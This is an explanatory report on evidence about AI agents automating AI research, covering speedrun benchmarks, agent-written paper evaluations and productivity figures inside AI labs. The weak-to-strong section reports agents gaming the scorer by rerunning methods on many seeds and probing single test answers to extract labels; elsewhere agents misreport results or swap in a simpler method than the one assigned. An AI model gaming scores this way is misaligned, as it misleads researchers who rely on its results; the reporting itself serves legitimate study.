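In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Most of the first 20 imported or adapted existing techniques, and only one was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total speedup of 31 times. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research.

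Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, though not noticeably more so than those in recent human records. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. These four records are hard to draw conclusions from because they don't show how much guidance the agents received, how often they failed or how much computing power they used.

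METR dealt with this in its July study by running the agents itself and counting the whole cost. For comparison, it first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%, or around 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the contributors' reported hours. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

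The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind the research papers that inspired some of the records, and another 500 hours or so that one contributor spent over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and they each spent only a few thousand dollars of their own on chips across all their records.

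The cost of each further 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the Jones law, each doubling of efficiency multiplies that cost by 2^β, so a nearly constant cost implies a β close to zero, which suggests that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Before the nineteenth record, each 1% cost only about $200, but the figure is low because many early improvements came from other people's research, which the estimate does not count.

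METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and up to five days per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvement that held up when METR timed their code again. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

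METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. To get the most for its money, a company would switch to people before reaching the horizon, as soon as the next dollar achieved more with a person than with the agent. Agents that never fell behind people at any budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this were true across frontier AI research, such research would count as automated by many definitions.

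Noise in the timings made the agents' own records of their progress look better than their final results. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code. If none were faster, but each timing had a typical random error of 0.3%, the luckiest variant would still seem almost 1% faster. METR therefore timed every apparent improvement at least 40 times before accepting it.

Some of the real gains were of doubtful value. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step lost time. Most of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer rejected a change that stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, because it was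 too closely fitted to that target.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the percentages. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, but making the experiments cheaper would not raise the horizon much. People could achieve a 1.5% improvement for about $3,750, so unless Opus 4.8 also found more improvements, its horizon could not exceed that amount even if its whole run had been free.

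The choice of models is a bigger reason for caution. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 spends less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, both of which would help on these tasks. The study also measured agents working alone. People and agents together might do better than either alone, though METR has found that AI assistance can make people less productive.

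### Why both results can be true

In one test an AI made training 52 times as fast, and in the other the gain was 1.5%. Most of the difference comes from the starting code. A skilled person can make Anthropic's code four times as fast in four to eight hours. That speedup equals about 140 successive gains of 1%, so at METR's wage of $150 an hour, each 1% costs between $4 and $9. On the speedrun each 1% costs about $2,500, roughly 300 to 600 times as much. By that measure, Anthropic's code has many easy improvements left to make, while 38 contributors had already made most of the easy ones on the speedrun. Other agents had also worked on the speedrun, and in the apple-picking model they would already have made the improvements that a new agent is best at finding.

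The two tasks also depend on different abilities. Standard techniques from the literature can greatly speed up inefficient code, and language models have very good recall of that literature. When METR started agents from an older record of about five minutes, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records that were in its training data. METR discarded those runs. At record 78, the agents showed no knowledge of later records, so they had to find improvements themselves.

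Part of the difference may come from the models, because Anthropic's best result came from Mythos Preview and METR's from Opus 4.8. Running one model on both tasks would show how much this matters. The difference in models is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because even a person needs much less effort to gain each 1% on Anthropic's code.

Work inside an AI company probably includes both kinds of task. The code for its largest training runs resembles the speedrun, because specialists have already spent a long time on it. A researcher's code for a new experiment is more like Anthropic's test, since nobody has had time to optimise it. Agents could therefore save researchers many hours on their experiments while making the largest runs only slightly more efficient. If a 1.5% improvement carried over to a 100-day training run that cost $400 million, it would save $6 million, far more than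 the agent cost, but would shorten the run by only a day and a half.

### What the scores leave out

Models can score highly on these tests without being able to replace researchers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model's AI research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, but "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

 

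One reason is that people had already chosen the problem, such as improving training time or the score on a particular test. An agent that starts from that choice skips a hard part of research. METR looked for a problem with steady past progress, one clear measure and results that take few resources to check, because these make it easier to compare agents with people. It cautions that simplifying AI research in this way could make agents seem more useful than they are.

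Many goals in AI development are also less clear than a benchmark score. A company that post-trains an assistant wants it to write well, reason correctly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and improving one of these can make another worse. People have to agree on how much each quality matters before an automatic score can combine them. The agent that beat Google on function calling never had to make such a trade-off.

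Experiments on these benchmarks are cheap. One timed run of the speedrun takes less than 90 seconds on eight chips and costs about 50 cents at typical rental prices, so an agent can afford to try hundreds of small changes and keep the few that work. Nobody could afford to try 650 variants on a frontier model, where METR notes that the value of a new method for the first stage of training may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing power.

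Finally, an improvement to a small model may not help a large one. The speedrun has produced at least one idea that did, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A person came up with Muon, the only invention among the speedrun's first 20 records, and the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' changes in METR's study would be less useful for other models, because most of those changes tuned settings for this particular model.

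## Open-ended research by AI agents

In benchmarks of machine-learning engineering, people have already chosen the problem and how to score the answer. Open-ended research requires choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, interpreting the results and noticing when an approach has failed. Agents tested in 2026 could run all the experiments for such a project, but they chose poor experiments and settled for weak answers. They did far better on unsolved problems for which people had already built an automatic scoring method.

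### Two rejected papers

One obvious way to test AI research agents is to submit their papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Reviewers have accepted a few, but acceptance depends a good deal on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

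Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

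One question was whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model, which makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without the correct answers and use a property specific to that kind of model.

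Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for chips, and a computer with open internet access. It could ask for reviews of its drafts from a second copy of the model and from outside AI reviewing tools. The agents read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

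The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 for the persona paper and 1 for the detector paper on a scale from 1 to 6. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and found a few minor findings interesting. But the agents had tested their ideas on artificial or hand-picked data and drawn conclusions that did not follow. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could help after finding that the few it tried did not.

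### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds: misjudging what a publishable result requires, responding uncreatively to flaws in the research design, failing to back out of dead ends, using time and money poorly, and forgetting instructions. These often occurred together in the logs.

The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a small test, and did the same with the next, so they ended up with the least interesting one. A small test often misses a real effect. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting that a good idea works, an agent that tests each idea once will discard about 70% of its good ideas.

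Criticism from the agents' own reviewer did not help much. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors made later. However, it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again with a new approach, although they could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related weakness in AI-written reviews, which put too much emphasis on technical validity and too little on novelty.

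The AI reviewer rejected both papers, and both were bad, so nobody can tell from these runs whether it would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Using the reviewer to train the writer, as in the experiments where models learned from their own approved answers, would require a reviewer that can tell good papers from bad ones.

The agents also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, though they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which the agents had been told to respect, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

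To find out whether the model or the scaffold had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small to support firm conclusions, and it too ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

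### What two papers can show

Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence about a success rate. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still have a 25% chance of failing both attempts. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, the probability of two rejections was about half.

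Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the same faults appeared with a different model and scaffold. More time or computing power would probably not have changed the outcome, because Claude left much of its budget unused and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. Extra reasoning did help. In trial runs without it, Claude's papers were so poor that the researchers did not send them to the authors.

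The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A blind comparison with the original papers would have been a stricter test. The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews and the logs for the one paper that is now public. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model can do in frontier AI research.

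Earlier attempts with weaker models often failed before there was a paper to grade. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the hypotheses and plans, and Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude models from 2025, wrote the code and the text. Three of the four attempts failed. In one, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the method it was meant to test with a simpler, familiar one. The agents also went ahead with a comparison when their baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless. They also described ordinary work as the first of its kind.

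The fourth attempt produced a paper that was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. The paper showed that a plausible way of detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules does not work well, so a negative result can be worth publishing if the experiments support it. However, Trehan and Chopra helped the agents with two of the hardest parts of open-ended research. They chose the four ideas themselves, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them, and they usually decided when to stop a failing experiment.

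The newer agents in the shadow evaluation handled the engineering and did not exaggerate. They dropped attractive claims that the data contradicted, and they caught the errors when their subagents misreported results. But like the older agents, they misjudged how much their experiments had proved, this time by declaring failure on weak evidence rather than success.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

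In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much better result from agents working on an unsolved problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They asked the agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels without learning the mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

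If W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and P is its accuracy under the new method, the share of the gap that the method closes is

(P − W) / (S − W).

If W is 60% and S is 80%, closing 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and closing 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and closed 97%. The agents proposed their own methods, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings on a common forum. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000.

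The comparison somewhat favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by running the same method from many random starting points and keeping the highest-scoring run. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks.

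Even so, luck and cheating are unlikely to explain most of the result, because the best method also worked on new kinds of data. According to figures quoted in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, it closed 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, where it doubled the human result. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They had not used the agents' best method, and they suspect that they did not get a clear enough signal from the larger model.

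Besides the problem and the score, people gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction to explore. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels, and their best result was worse. As with the apple-picking robots, adding copies of one model helps little if they all try the same things.

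Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended project from beginning to end, while Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that an automatic verifier scores. The agents could choose their methods but had a fixed goal, so whether the research was open-ended depends on the definition. They never had to decide whether a finding was interesting or how much evidence was enough, because their work was judged by its score.

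The lack of a score may also explain why the agents in the shadow evaluation did not cheat. Their reviewer's verdict was much harder to manipulate than a list of labels.

A follow-up in August addressed the problem of transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents design training methods and data to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery, without making the models less capable. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those they had worked with.

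This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, though a 4.7-fold change in scale is still modest. It does not widen the range of problems much, since the researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. In both experiments, people had done the hard work of turning a vague aim into a measurable score before the agents started.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

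Research ideas that seem promising can turn out badly when someone tries them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea about language models. An AI generated 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote the other 19. The researchers were assigned ideas at random, did not know their source, and spent about 100 hours on average turning each one into a short paper. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source either, then graded the results. The table compares their average scores out of 10 with those the ideas had received before anyone tried them.

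| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lower on every measure once the projects were completed. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The more lasting lesson is that even expert reviewers' scores for an idea on paper were a poor guide to how the project turned out.

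Anthropic has compared the next steps Claude proposes in open-ended research with those its researchers took. The company went through records of researchers working with Claude on problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the record up to each moment and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

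These percentages are inflated because the test included only moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose the same model makes a better suggestion than the researchers 64% of the time when they take a wrong turn and 20% of the time when they don't. If they take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. For it to be better more than half the time, over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be wrong turns. Such a model could still be a useful adviser to somebody who is stuck, as long as a person could tell when to listen to it.

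The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to imagine their results while knowing how the researcher's choice had turned out. Si and colleagues found that AI ideas in particular look worse once somebody tries them.

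### The dispute over research taste

Anthropic sees the next-step test as an early sign that models may acquire "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and abandon bad ones. It also argues that progress could speed up even if they never do, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does that work, each researcher can direct far more of it.

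That second argument is sound for work that people can check quickly. It is weaker for open-ended projects, because an expert needs days to grade a single agent-written paper carefully. A researcher who delegated ten projects could spend weeks finding out that none had worked.

Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary. They suggest that if only the final result matters, trying a wide variety of approaches may work as well as using good judgement to choose among them. In their experiment, some directions succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail.

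The cheaper each attempt is, the more a variety of ideas can make up for weaker judgement about which to try. In the earlier example, good judgement raised the success rate from one idea in 20 to one in five, which saves an average of 15 attempts per success. At $50 an attempt, that saves $750, less than the researcher's time is worth, but at $1 million an attempt it saves $15 million. Trying many ideas was cheap in the April experiment because each training run took less than two hours on a small model. It would cost much more in research that needs experiments near the scale of the leading models. People also supplied some of the variety, since the agents tended to choose similar directions when left to themselves.

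Trehan and Chopra see a deeper obstacle in the training data. Published papers describe what worked and rarely mention failed attempts, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn which approaches to avoid. Wen and colleagues reply that automated researchers record every failed attempt, and that developers could train later models on these records.

Such records would help only if the agents had judged their failures correctly. The logs of the shadow evaluation would list several ambitious ideas as dead ends when the experiments had been too small to show whether they worked, and a model trained on those logs might learn to give up even sooner. Experts at an AI company can read the logs and correct the mistake, but a sealed system would have to notice it without help.

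Some of the agents' faults, such as forgetting a page limit or misjudging how much work fits into a day, look easier to fix than a lack of taste. Better training or a better scaffold might remove them. Kirgis and colleagues had already told the agents to spend longer exploring, with little effect. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the trial runs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research, and did not fix the main problems.

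The collaborators on the shadow evaluation disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became stuck on their first conclusions. They plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If the grades rise with each generation of models, that would support Anthropic's view that taste improves like other skills much more strongly than the next-step test does. If engineering scores keep rising and the grades do not, that would strengthen the case for a lasting barrier. Neither outcome would show how much taste AI progress requires, because that also depends on how much of the work on frontier models is open-ended research rather than raising a score that someone has already defined. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know this.

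## Automation of work inside AI companies

At AI companies, people still choose the research questions, but AI agents do a growing share of the work that follows. The companies' figures on this automation are only indirect evidence about an isolated AI system, because such a system would have no staff and no new chips.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code in spring 2026 as in 2024. Its researchers estimated in March that AI had quadrupled their output. In November, outside reviewers concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Though they differ, all three figures could be roughly right because they measure different things.

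### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code.

The 80% figure is Claude's share of the lines of code that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the other 20% includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a similar share for his company's models, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. He was counting code that the models wrote or co-wrote, which could include changes that a person mostly wrote.

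A typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* measures the rise from early 2023, which makes little difference because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, which would imply a slightly larger rise because output was already climbing in 2025.

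The two figures seem inconsistent. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Yet one Anthropic employee reports having written no code for about five months. Automatically generated code and the gaps in Anthropic's records probably explain much of this discrepancy. If so, people now write far less than a fifth of the code.

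Claude's code also seems to work more often than it used to. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. Staff disagree about whether other engineers can easily build on the code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal.

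### What staff think they gain

A more direct measure is what researchers call uplift, or how much more people produce with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude extra work they did only because AI made it easier.

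Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It suspects that respondents did not fully allow for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The post's author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the fourfold figure were correct, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if they learned that the gain was much smaller. A credible measurement would therefore narrow a large disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive.

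In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR objected to their framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A larger survey would fix only the sample size.

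### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

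The journalist Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, the level at which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human help.

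*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

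Claude was thus judging its own contribution, which it could overrate. It could also miss human work that left no written record, such as a conversation in which people decided what to try next. Anthropic could check for these errors by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

The jump from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how much changed. If most tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of them past that level together. Anthropic would then have switched from directing Claude closely to supervising it loosely on those tasks, which saves people time but does not make the work 26 times as productive. The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure how much each task matters, and a decision about which model to train may affect progress more than hundreds of bug fixes.

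### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements.

OpenAI's agents still need a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in OpenAI's definition. The figure leaves out failed tasks and doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a change of approach. It is also an average over the six months, so the newest agents may need less help. Another AI system sorted the tasks by length and outcome, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes.

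Researchers are delegating work to AI agents at a quickly rising rate. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

Running time is a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts for as much as one that solves a problem in the same time. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 4.1 times its human research staff, but the company does not claim this.

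According to OpenAI's breakdown of the work, agents' output in January was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August they were writing more of this code, giving more technical help and doing more monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their work.

The growth in technical help seems to have removed a real obstacle. Researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments don't work. These changes are better evidence of a benefit than token counts, because they show that researchers need less help from their colleagues. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its supply of computing power had grown too.

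### From more code to more progress

If engineers produce eight times as much code, the expected speedup in research depends on what the extra code does and how much of the research process is writing code.

Lines of code measure how much engineers produce, but not how useful it is. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. The first 100 are as useful as before, but the other 700 are each worth only a tenth as much, perhaps because they are long-winded or serve minor purposes. The engineer's output has then grown eightfold in lines but only 1.7-fold in value. Anthropic itself calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research made the same argument about Claude's share of the code, guessing that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets them generate low-value code with so little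 effort.

Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if the company would never have paid someone to do it, the company gained whatever the reduction in errors is worth, rather than four years of labour.

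People also have to check the code. If an engineer spent one day a week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take eight days a week, even if writing the code took no time. The company must review faster, review less thoroughly or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

Anthropic now has an automated reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company estimates that if the tool had reviewed every past change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

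Research involves much more than coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has proposed a way to convert the eightfold rise in code into an uplift for researchers, though others at METR disagree with him. A reader of his post considers the strictest case, in which every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Amdahl's law then applies. If coding took up half of researchers' time, even instantaneous coding would let them complete only twice as many projects, with twice as much code.

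Code could grow eightfold in this case only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of researchers' time. Researchers also read, plan experiments and interpret results, so coding probably took up less than that. If so, much of the extra code must be for something other than more projects of the old kind. It might be less valuable, or researchers might be writing more code per project because it now takes less effort, for example by building tools they once did without.

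Some of this substitution is useful. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test many more product ideas in code at lower cost, although it finds good ones about as often as before. If such a team tests twice as many ideas and the same share succeed, it will have twice as many successes. It gains much less if the extra ideas are ones it would previously have rejected for good reason. Anthropic has noticed this problem too, as its employees now generate far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

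### Studies outside the companies

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that directly measured AI's effect on developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

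These developers thought they were producing 1.25 times as much with AI when they were producing 0.84 times as much, so they overestimated the uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the fourfold estimate at Anthropic for the same error would reduce it to about 2.7. The error may not be the same size there, since Anthropic's staff use much better models and have had more practice with them. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

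The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used tools built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects so well that an assistant had less to add. The sample was small, and the margin of error ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it the next February. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks these figures are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out would shrink the measured benefit. As AI improves, finding people willing to work without it becomes harder, which makes a fair trial harder to run.

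METR has also used surveys, which avoid this difficulty but rely on people's own judgement. Respondents to its 2026 survey reported an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, at most half the median in Anthropic's poll. Even this range may be too high, since participants in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match.

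The study supports the argument that lines of code overstate output, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, because AI companies differ from software makers in general. Much of a research company's code is for experiments that it never releases but that can still be worth running.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI research itself comes from METR's review of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to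 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times for all causes combined.

Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal votes on Slack, staff estimated in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the votes as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by as much.

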